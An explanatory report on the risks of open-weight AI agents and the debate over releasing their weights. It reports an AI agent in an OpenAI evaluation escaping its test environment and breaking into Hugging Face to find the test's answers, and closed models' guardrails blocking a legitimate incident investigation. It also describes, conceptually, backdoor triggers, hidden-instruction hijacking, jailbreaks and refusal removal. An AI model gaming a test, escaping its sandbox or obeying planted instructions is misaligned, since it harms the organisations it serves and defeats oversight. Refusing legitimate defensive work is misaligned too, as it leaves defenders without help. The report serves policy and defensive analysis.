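# Open-weight AI agents with dangerous behaviours that adversaries can trigger: the risks and the release debate

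## What open-weight agents are and how an adversary can trigger harm

An open-weight AI agent is a language model that anyone can download and run, connected to tools such as email, a web browser or a command line so it can carry out tasks. Companies use these agents to write software, answer customers and search their records. The model runs on computers outside its developer's control, so the developer cannot watch how people use it, correct it remotely or withdraw it. An adversary can make such an agent do harm by planting a hidden behaviour in the model, concealing an instruction in something the agent will read, getting past its safety training with a carefully written prompt, or removing that training from their own copy.

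Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether developers should release the weights of their strongest models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly. The strongest open-weight models are near the front of the field. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports scores from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), which tracks capability over time on one continuous scale. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

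### What a download contains

A language model computes what text should come next from the text it has received. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the stages of training in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour, in this case so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Every stage changes the same weights, so the developer can't lock the refusals in a separate file. NIST warns that attackers can later target the refusals to recover abilities that fine-tuning had curbed.

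A model is open-weight when anyone can download its weights and run them. For example, Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face for independent deployment, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. Open-source, in the strict sense, also requires releasing the training data and code, so that outsiders can see what went into the model and try to rebuild it. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), points out that the most capable open-weight models do not meet that standard. Users of a closed model never hold the weights and instead exchange text with a service that the developer runs or licenses.

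The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM-5.2 model and also offers the model through its own online service. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) cautions that tests through Z.ai's service might have given different results, especially on security and safeguards. The term "open-weight" therefore describes what people can do with a model, not the protections a particular company places around it.

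Some open-weight models are too large to run on a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as "3T-class", meaning it has roughly three trillion weights. At one byte per weight, it needs about three terabytes of memory, which a rented cluster of servers can provide. A criminal group or a medium-sized firm could afford to rent one, and smaller open-weight models need far less memory.

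### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent adds a program around the model that turns some of the text into actions, in a loop:

1. The program assembles an input from the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and whatever data the task calls for.
2. The model produces an output, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as a database query.
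3. The program carries out the request with the accounts and permissions that the deployer has given it.
4. The program adds the result to the input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the permissions in step 3 limit the damage. An agent that can read only one order can leak only that order, whatever an attacker does. Second, the model receives instructions and data, such as the system prompt, a customer's complaint and the contents of a web page, as one stream of text. It can rely only on its training to distinguish its deployer's commands from text that looks like a command. NIST compares this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack on websites in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

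Suppose an online shop runs a customer-support agent on a downloaded open-weight model. The agent reads incoming mail, queries the customer database and can run commands on one of the shop's servers, where it reissues invoices and unpacks customers' attachments. Customers can also message it through a chat window on the shop's website. When one customer writes that a parcel never arrived, the agent looks up the order, finds that the courier lost it, runs a script to create a replacement order, and sends an apology. Nobody at the shop approves each step. The agent's database account can read every customer's record, because the shop cannot know in advance who will write.

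The example is close to what vendors already sell. Amazon (2026) announced Ergo as a model that customers can run on their own hardware and adapt with their own data, and showed it triaging a weekend's customer-support email from a single prompt with no further human input.

### Four routes to harm

Agents can cause harm without an adversary. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews a July 2026 incident in which an AI agent in an OpenAI evaluation broke into production systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI attributed this to extreme optimisation of a narrow evaluation goal; nobody had planted a backdoor in the agent or slipped it instructions. In the routes below, an adversary deliberately causes harm by either supplying a trigger, which is an input or condition that sets off a harmful behaviour otherwise absent, or altering the model so that it needs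 no trigger.

| Route | Attacker | Access the attacker needs | Who suffers | What open release changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone who tampered with the model before the shop installed it | A hand in its training or distribution, then any channel that carries the trigger | The shop and its customers | More people can circulate altered copies; outsiders can also inspect the weights |
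| Agent hijacking | Anyone who can write to the shop | An email account | The shop and its customers | The attacker can rehearse on an identical model |
| Jailbreak | A user of the chat window | Ordinary user access | The shop and its other customers, sometimes outsiders | The attacker can rehearse on an identical model |
| Private copy without refusals | Anyone with the weights and enough computing power | The download | People with no connection to the shop | It makes the route available |

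A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model or its files and that stays dormant until its trigger appears. If the shop's copy contains one, the agent may handle thousands of emails correctly, then send the customer database to an outside address when an email contains an odd but innocent-looking phrase. NIST describes two ways to plant a backdoor. An attacker can leave poisoned text in public sources that developers scrape for training data. A third party can also plant one in a model it trains or fine-tunes, which other organisations then build on.

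In a 2025 slide presentation for NIST, Apostol Vassilev writes that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks". Closed developers share part of the risk, since they scrape the same web and employ people who might turn against them. Open release adds to the risk because anyone can download a model, alter it and publish the result under a similar name. The shop may have no provenance for the model it installs, meaning no verifiable record of where the weights came from and whether anyone has changed them since. However, a shop that holds the weights can examine them or pay an expert to do so, which a customer of a closed service cannot. How much this helps depends on whether inspection and testing can find a planted trigger, which is an empirical question.

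Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, requires much less of the attacker. It diverts an agent with instructions hidden in the data it reads. Here the attacker emails the support address like any customer and includes text meant for the agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of three outcomes that closely match the support agent's permissions: downloading and running an untrusted program, sending out user data in bulk, and emailing personalised phishing messages to the user's contacts. The testers often succeeded at all three. They tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024, so the numbers are out of date, but the design weakness they exploited remains.

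An attacker can hijack the shop's agent or trigger a backdoor in it by emailing the same inbox, but the two attacks call for different defences. A hijacking email has to contain the harmful instruction in some form, so a filter that looks for instructions in incoming mail may catch it. An email that triggers a backdoor needs to contain only the trigger, because the harmful behaviour is already in the weights. The two also support different accusations. A government test that finds a model easy to hijack measures how susceptible that model is in that agent under those conditions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* states that such a result does not reveal a backdoor or show what the developer intended.

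Closed models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attackers found at least one successful attack against each of 13 leading models in a public competition with more than 400 participants and over 250,000 attempts. But when a model's weights are open, attackers can run the shop's exact model themselves, test thousands of emails against it and send only the one that works, and no provider sees the failures or closes their account. Attackers who have the weights can also mount stronger attacks than those who can only query a service, as NIST notes in discussing stolen models.

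This advantage is limited because an attacker can sometimes develop an attack on one model and use it against another whose weights they have never seen. CAISI found that attacks that beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones.

A jailbreak is a prompt, entered by the agent's own user, that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In the shop's chat window, a user might try to extract another customer's address or get the agent to write and run malicious code on the shop's server. Rehearsing on a private copy helps this attacker in the same way as it helps the hijacker. Some users want only the forbidden output, such as working attack code to use against people outside the shop. Open release gives these users a simpler option than a jailbreak.

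An attacker can download the model and remove its refusals through further fine-tuning or "abliteration", an edit to the weights that suppresses refusal behaviour. CFG counts thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants of advanced open-weight models already on Hugging Face, so an attacker doesn't need to make one. If the attacker connects such a copy to the kinds of tools the support agent has, it can read a stolen mailbox, search a stolen database and run commands on a machine the attacker has broken into. With a closed model, the attacker would have to steal the weights or get each request past a provider who may be monitoring them. In *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) singles out open-weight models as the case where misuse is harder to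 prevent and trace.

The shop plays no part in that last example, and this is the most important difference among the routes. Backdoors, hijacking and jailbreaks turn a deployed agent against the organisation that runs it or the people it serves. That organisation has a reason to prevent the harm, and it can narrow the agent's permissions, choose its supplier with care, or require a person to approve risky commands. The owner of a private copy without refusals wants to use it against other people, who had no say in which model was installed or what it could reach. An argument about release that relies on careful deployment can therefore address the danger to the shop but not the danger to outsiders. The size of the danger to outsiders depends on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools.

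### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Developers protect models with model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards, such as refusing to help with an attack, are trained into the weights. System-level safeguards are placed around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and bans on abusive accounts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) update describes developers combining protections across training, deployment and later monitoring, so that if one fails, another may still work.

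When the shop installs its open-weight model, it gets the refusals that training produced but none of the filters, monitoring staff or account controls that the developer may run around its own online service. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 reflected this difference. CAISI ran the American closed models with the system-level safeguards that the public gets and the open-weight models with none, since that is how self-hosters receive them. The comparison is fair for a shop that adds no safeguards of its own, but it understates what a careful shop could achieve by putting a filter in front of the inbox, logging every database query and blocking users who misbehave.

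A model's refusals come with its weights, but whoever downloads the weights can edit the refusals. CAISI states that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those resist jailbreaks. It treats its own misuse results as a lower bound because its testers used only prompts. The refusals still help the shop, which does not want to remove them, against customers who try to jailbreak the model. They only delay someone with a private copy, who can edit them out or find a version that someone else has edited.

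When the operator of a closed service discovers a new jailbreak, it can change the model or the filter for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone running the old version stays exposed until they install the new one, and an attacker can keep the old one indefinitely.

### Reading an attack success rate

Tests of these weaknesses usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers send the support agent 200 emails with hidden instructions and it leaks customer data in response to 20 of them, the rate is 10%.

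An attacker can send many emails, so even a low success rate per email can give them a good chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance, an attacker who sent ten would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. According to the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* update, sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, a success rate of only 7% per attempt would produce that result.

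Real attempts are not independent. When CAISI tried five hijacking tasks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would have made success almost certain. The gap suggests that repetition helped much less on some tasks than on others. The average also gives equal weight to tasks that cause unequal harm. One task was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was stealing files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom.

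A low attack success rate can be misleading, because a support agent that refused to open any mail would score 0% and be useless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agent research, therefore recommends that testers publish how often attacks succeed, how well the agent does its ordinary work, and what permissions it had during the test.

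## The case against releasing the weights of the strongest agents

Opponents of releasing the strongest models rarely object to open weights in general. They argue that above some level of capability a developer should keep the weights private, because publishing them gives up nearly every means of correcting a mistake. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made this argument about future models in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They accepted that openness had so far done more good than harm and that the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they expected that some models would soon be able to help people build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and they argued that developers should not release those models openly, at least at first. They added that release might become safe later, as safeguards improved and society became better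 prepared.

People who make this case today more readily say that open weights are risky than that they should be withheld. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denies that Anthropic, the closed-model company he runs, ever sought a ban. He also writes that open weights may carry a higher risk than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply and released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He wants mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander reports that he looked for leaders of the side favouring restrictions and found nobody who admitted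 to being one.

Closed-model companies stand to gain from scrutiny of their open rivals. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies. That is a reason to check Anthropic's factual claims carefully, but researchers outside the companies make many of the same points. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), the MIT researcher Stephen Casper warned that such models spread "rapidly and permanently". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes open releases as irreversible, though it makes no policy recommendations. Casper wants to make open release safer, not end it.

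### A release cannot be recalled

Developers test a model before releasing it, but they cannot find everything it might do. Seger and colleagues point out that users sometimes draw new capabilities out of a model many months after its release. Anyone who fine-tunes an open model or connects it to new tools can also change how it behaves, so a good test result may not hold for the altered version. A developer may therefore discover a dangerous behaviour only after thousands of people have the weights.

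A closed provider can correct its model for everyone, but old open weights stay in circulation. Platforms such as Hugging Face can delete their copies. Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a significant barrier to casual misuse, but it doesn't stop a determined person who has already saved a copy or finds one elsewhere.

Wrongly withholding a model is therefore easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. A developer who withholds a model can release it next month, losing a month's benefits and perhaps some customers, but cannot recall the weights once others have downloaded them. If the possible harm is severe and nobody can yet estimate its likelihood, waiting leaves the developer free to decide either way later.

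Some users also have reason to reject a safety update. Updates to ordinary software usually benefit users by repairing faults that could hurt them. But Seger and colleagues observe that a safety update to a model often removes one of its abilities. Attackers will keep the old version, and other users who valued the lost ability may do the same.

Supporters of open release reply that deployers can update their own copies. How much this helps depends on who is in danger. Suppose researchers discover a phrase that triggers a backdoor in the model behind the online shop's support agent. The shop wants a fix, and can block the phrase in its inbox until one is available. The main danger is that it never learns of the problem or never acts on it. Seger and colleagues cite evidence that people who build on open-source software fail to apply patches more often than not. If the researchers instead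 discover that the model can break into hospital networks, updating the shop's copy would not protect the hospitals, because an attacker would keep the old weights.

Another reply is that closed weights can also leak or be stolen. Seger and colleagues note that Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within a week the weights had leaked to the public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Stolen weights would be as hard to recall as published ones. Even so, publishing the weights makes them available to every attacker, rather than leaving a chance that some will get them.

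A provider's power to withdraw a model also puts honest customers at risk. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export two Claude models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A provider that can patch a model for everyone can also change or remove it without notice, a risk that customers who hold their own weights don't face.

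Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released, whether the model is a small chatbot or the strongest agent available. A stronger model only makes a mistaken release more harmful.

### Nobody outside can watch a private copy

Anthropic automatically screens queries to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Providers that let customers fine-tune a closed model can also inspect the training data they submit. Developers lose these safeguards when someone runs downloaded weights, because they see neither the queries nor the training data and have no account to close. According to Bengio and colleagues, it is also unclear who should be held responsible when someone modifies an open model to cause harm.

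Researchers then have to estimate misuse from outside. AJ Vicens's January 2026 Reuters article, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, described a search that found thousands of servers running open models outside the major platforms' controls. In hundreds of cases, someone had removed the guardrails. These figures measure opportunities for crime rather than how many crimes took place.

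Casper gives more direct evidence that offenders value the lack of monitoring. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, which found that offenders favour open-source image generators. These run offline on the offender's own device, where others have little chance to moderate or detect what they produce.

The argument from lost monitoring also applies to models that are neither agents nor the most capable, such as those image generators. But monitoring matters more for agents, because a long break-in takes an agent many steps. With a closed model, each step passes through the provider's servers, giving the provider another chance to notice.

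The size of the strongest models may partly restore oversight, because companies that rent out the hardware to run them could check their customers. Seger and colleagues doubted that computing costs would deter attackers for long. In 2023, hardware for running the largest Llama 2 model rented for about $4 an hour. An attacker might also need only a few answers, such as the location of one critical flaw.

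The argument is weaker for honest deployers, who can monitor their own agents.

### One flaw can reach many products

Companies have reason to build on the best model they can get, so the strongest open model is likely to end up inside many products. Seger and colleagues describe how a model's flaws carry over when companies apply it to new tasks, fine-tune it or combine it with other tools. If someone has planted a trigger in the original weights and it survives these changes, the same phrase could work against a shop, a clinic and a bank.

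When firms share a model, one planted trigger can expose all of them at once. Suppose 1,000 firms run agents, and any given model has a 1% chance of containing a planted trigger. If the firms all use unrelated models, an average of ten will be exposed, and the actual number will usually fall between five and fifteen. If they all use the same model, there is a 99% chance that no firm is exposed and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are. The average is still ten, but the worst case is far worse. This matters most when the damage grows faster than the number of victims, as it would if every hospital in a region had to stop work on the same day.

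Widely shared software has carried common flaws for decades. Seger and colleagues accept the comparison with AI models, but they tentatively conclude that open release favours attackers more for advanced AI than for ordinary software, because they expect models to be harder to repair. A software patch usually removes the fault completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Researchers often cannot find the cause of a model's bad behaviour, and their fixes tend to be partial.

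Shared failure by itself is a weak argument against openness, because closed models concentrate risk too. If the 1,000 firms all rented one closed model, they would share its triggers just as fully. But the provider would know its customers and could correct the model for all of them at once. Corrections to open models spread slowly and unevenly, which makes the argument stronger. Casper describes the supply chains for these models as so complex that it is very difficult to monitor what is going on.

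This argument depends partly on the model being the strongest available, since strong models attract users. Price and licence terms also attract users, so a popular mid-sized model could spread a flaw just as widely. The flaw would spread through chatbots as well as agents, though it can do more damage when triggered in an agent.

### Attackers can rehearse in private

An attacker who can download the model behind the shop's agent can test hijacking emails on it in private, whereas testing them on a closed model risks discovery. The attacker can also use the weights to find emails that work faster than by trial and error. Seger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to automatically generate strings of characters that made the models comply when added to a harmful request. The method also worked against closed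 models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

All of those models are now obsolete, but Bengio and colleagues still warn that attackers may use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. If so, open releases also endanger people who use only closed models.

However, an attacker with a copy of the model may not know the shop's system prompt, its email filters or the permissions it has granted the agent. The shop may also have fine-tuned its model, and even the same model can respond differently to the same email on two occasions. Rehearsing the attack on a copy therefore improves the attacker's odds but doesn't guarantee success, and the shop can use its own copy to look for the same weaknesses.

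Attackers can privately rehearse attacks on any model that they can download and their target uses, not only the strongest, although a successful attack is worth more if the model is popular. They can rehearse jailbreaks on models that are not agents, but rehearsing a hijacking matters mainly for agents, because agents act on what they read.

### An agent turns a bad output into an action

An agent can run a malicious command that a chatbot could only write. In 2023, Seger and colleagues discussed AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 work through a series of steps towards a goal. They warned that combining a model with tools could create abilities and risks that nobody had tested in the model alone. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the international report, called autonomous agents the central threat in an AFP interview that The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer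 Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He was speaking of all agents, not only those with open weights.

This argument depends by definition on the model being an agent, and partly on its strength, because a weak model is more likely to lose track of a long task. It does not depend on the weights being open. The programmer antirez, in a reply to Amodei, calls open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab, probably while staff are testing a new model. He cites the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent.

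The first accident may happen at a lab, but a lab that loses control of its own agent wants to stop it and may be able to shut it down. Open release adds private copies that no outsider can switch off. Their owners choose the agents' tools and permissions, and may want the harm to happen.

### Why the objection is to the strongest models

None of these arguments would justify withholding a weak model. Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of release may outweigh the risks when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The case against release therefore also depends on the premise that the strongest models can do severe harm. Rambhatla, who led security tests of open models, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the potential consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful.

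Expectations about when open models would become dangerous have changed quickly. Seger and colleagues wrote of the near future, and in August 2026 Alexander wrote that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. The next month, Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such a model already existed. They found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and judged that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards. They also acknowledged that defenders could use it.

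In April, Anthropic gave a comparable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Their head start lasted about five months. A developer that immediately publishes its weights gives defenders no such lead. A lead matters most for the strongest model, because attackers do not yet have an equivalent.

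Comparing each new release only with what is already available can hide a growing danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5%, each might look acceptable, but together they would raise it by 63%. Opponents of release therefore have reason to set a limit on total risk as well as on the risk each model adds.

Seger and colleagues argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness without publishing the weights. They could give auditors privileged access, let customers fine-tune a model through a monitored service, or release it in stages and watch how people use it. But limits on fine-tuning restrict what outside researchers can learn, and a staged release delays the benefits. The developer also usually decides who gets access and on what terms. In October 2026 Seger, now at the Tony Blair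 Institute, said that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor*.

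## The case for releasing the weights

Supporters of open release accept that nobody can recall a model's weights, but they argue that withholding them is dangerous too, because everyone else then depends on a few companies for models they can neither examine nor keep. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter of 24 July 2026, makes this case. The signers concede that altered versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models of comparable strength to the advanced AI that attackers use. They add that closed models are not necessarily safe, since attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

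The letter began with 25 companies, including Nvidia and Meta (Constantin, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, 2026), and had 235 by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Mozilla and Hugging Face signed, OpenAI and Google joined after the launch, and Anthropic did not sign. Both camps in this dispute have money at stake. Many of the signers stand to profit, and Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could raise sales of chips from firms like Nvidia.

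The US government came to a similar view. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). After reading 332 public comments, the NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended against restricting open weights "at this time" and in favour of monitoring, for instance of how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones. It admitted that this plan had a weakness, because evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after someone had released a model with the dangerous ability.

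A year later, the Trump administration was more favourable to open models. Its *2025 AI Action Plan*, dated 23 July 2025, praised them for freeing startups from dependence on a closed provider, serving organisations that cannot send sensitive data to a vendor, and making rigorous academic experiments possible. The plan left the decision about each release to the developer, but told federal agencies to create a supportive environment. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who campaigns for American open models, welcomed the change in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. He recalled that President Biden's executive order had said little about open models except to group them with others that needed testing before release.

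### Keeping the data and the model in-house

When the online shop's support agent runs on a closed model, every complaint and customer record it reads passes through the provider's computers. If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the provider never receives this data. This matters more to a hospital or a bank, which may not be allowed to send its records to an outside company. Lambert saw open models slowly becoming more common in health care in 2025 for this reason.

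The monitoring that opponents of release value reduces customers' privacy, because a provider can only catch misuse by looking at what customers send and sometimes storing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions that the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. A business that cannot accept such terms has to choose another model or host one itself.

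Self-hosting protects the data from the provider only. A hijacked agent can still email the customer database to a stranger, whoever owns the server.

Supporters also argue that nobody else can switch off a model that the deployer holds. Their best example is the export order of 12 June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable two Claude models worldwide. Anthropic's customers lost its strongest models but kept access to the others, while a deployer running its own open-weight model would have been unaffected. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic complied that day, although it disputed the grounds. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, but said the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official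 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

That independence has limits. A firm that rents the servers for its model can lose access to them. It also has only the version it downloaded, which will fall behind newer models, and the developer may keep the next version private.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence that open weights help defenders comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) later established that models running with reduced refusals had got out of their test environment during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face did not know this when it began to investigate. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's account, describes an attack by an autonomous agent running on an unknown model.

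The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, which are the passwords and keys that services use to identify themselves. Hugging Face's monitoring system, which is partly built on language models, flagged the activity. The responders then had to work out from a log of more than 17,000 events what the agent had done and in what order, which credentials it had touched, and which events were real damage rather than decoys.

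The responders first tried leading closed models through the providers' commercial services. They submitted large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code for analysis, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. It is hard to tell from the text alone whether a company is studying an attack on itself or a criminal is preparing one.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, and ran it on Hugging Face's own infrastructure. They used agents built on it to analyse the entire log, and reconstructed the timeline and the list of affected credentials in hours rather than the usual days. The attacker's data, including the credentials in it, never left the company's environment. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models when OpenAI contacted the company.

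The closed models failed because of their providers' rules, not for lack of ability, and providers can change those rules without publishing weights. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and raised its complaint with the providers.

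However, a trusted-access programme helps only those who have joined before they need it. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, wrote on the website of the security training company SANS, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Only self-hosting keeps sensitive data such as the stolen credentials in-house. With trusted access, Hugging Face would still have had to send them to an outside company, and if it had picked OpenAI, it would have been sending its evidence to the company whose models were attacking it.

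It is less clear how far the lesson extends to other companies. Hugging Face works with open models every day and has the hardware to run them. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion weights, according to Grid the Grey's *First Look*, so at one byte each it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory. In the comments under Hugging Face's account, one reader asked whether smaller companies without such machines were defenceless, and another replied that four small desktop AI computers would be enough. Even if that is right, a company has to set them up before the attack. Analysts at Forrester also point out that the responders had to make a high-stakes decision about their supply chain during an emergency. They gave a downloaded model a log full of live secrets, and an emergency is a bad time to start considering whether a model contains a backdoor. Hugging Face now advises defenders to have a capable model vetted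 and ready in advance.

The speed is also Hugging Face's own estimate, and it compares the work with the usual pace of an investigation, not with what a closed model that accepted the task would have achieved. Lee writes that even after the analysis, the team could not tell scattered pieces of test code from real malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

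Attackers can run GLM-5.2 too. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, joshuasaxe181906 expects a black market in access to such models and complains that the authorities had meanwhile denied defenders the strongest closed model. Both supporters and opponents of release can quote the post. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from a release is a question of marginal risk, and a single incident is not enough to settle it.

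When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it argued that open models help defenders. A world with open attack surfaces "must also have an open shield", the company wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also offered to have a GLM model scan open-source projects for bugs, which is useful, but a closed company could offer the same. Defenders need open weights for the benefit Hugging Face got, which is being able to use the model on secret material, for work a provider might refuse, whenever they choose.

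### What outsiders can learn from the weights

Anyone with an account can do a good deal of testing on a closed model by sending prompts and recording the answers, but outsiders can do more with the weights. They can keep a fixed copy and repeat a test months later, when the provider of a closed model might have changed it. They can attack the copy as freely as an adversary could. They can also study its internal workings by recording the numbers it computes while it processes a suspicious email, or by altering some of the weights to see which behaviour changes.

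GLM-5.2 shows the practical value of outside testing. Z.ai published no results on agent security, but CAISI tested the model and judged it probably more robust against hijacking than other open-weight models. It was less resistant than the American closed models. A shop choosing a model to handle its email can use that finding, and CAISI did not need Z.ai's consent to publish it.

NTIA called access to weights necessary for most useful testing. That seems too strong, because testers have learned a lot about closed models with prompts alone. NTIA also conceded that weights are not sufficient for more exhaustive testing, and it named training data and source code as the other critical pieces of any accountability system.

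This concession weakens the comparison with open-source software that the signers of Microsoft's letter rely on. They write that such software showed transparency can be more secure than obscurity. A programmer who reads source code can find the line that sends a customer database to a stranger, but weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and the harmful behaviour may be spread across many of them. Downloading the weights is more like receiving a finished program without its source code. The US federal government, in the same plan that encourages open weights, admits that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output.

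The missing training data matters especially for backdoors. If an attacker planted one by poisoning web pages, an inspector with the data could search for those pages and might see which phrase the attacker had paired with which behaviour. An inspector with only the weights has to work backwards from the model, and guessing the trigger is impractical. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible phrases, and trying a thousand every second would take about 32 years. A tester limited to prompts can do little except guess, which is a reason to want the weights, but the weights help only if researchers have better methods than guessing.

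Few deployers could use such methods themselves. The shop, for example, has nobody who can study a model's internals and no spare computing cluster. Supporters can fairly reply that it doesn't need them, because everyone who downloads the same release gets the same weights. One competent audit can therefore serve them all, just as most users of open-source software rely on others to read its code.

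This works only if the shop runs exactly the weights that the auditors examined, with no fine-tuning since. Somebody also has to pay for the audit, and because every user benefits whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to leave it to the others. Government testers such as CAISI can do some of these audits. The right to inspect a model is valuable, but deployers of an open model should still ask who has inspected it and what they looked for.

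### Research on how models work

Scientists who study the internals of models need weights to experiment on. Closed-model companies can use their own, but universities, non-profits and independent researchers mostly have no access to those weights. NTIA gives the example of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2, which outsiders used to study how reinforcement learning from human feedback works. OpenAI, a closed-model company, had introduced this technique, which fine-tunes a model on people's judgements of its answers.

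Lambert campaigns for releasing more than the weights. He wants models that are open-source in the strict sense, because researchers often need to know what a model learned from to find out why it behaves as it does. In July 2025 he warned on Interconnects that time to build such models was running out. Academics could end up with plenty of computing power but no models to study that still resembled the best ones.

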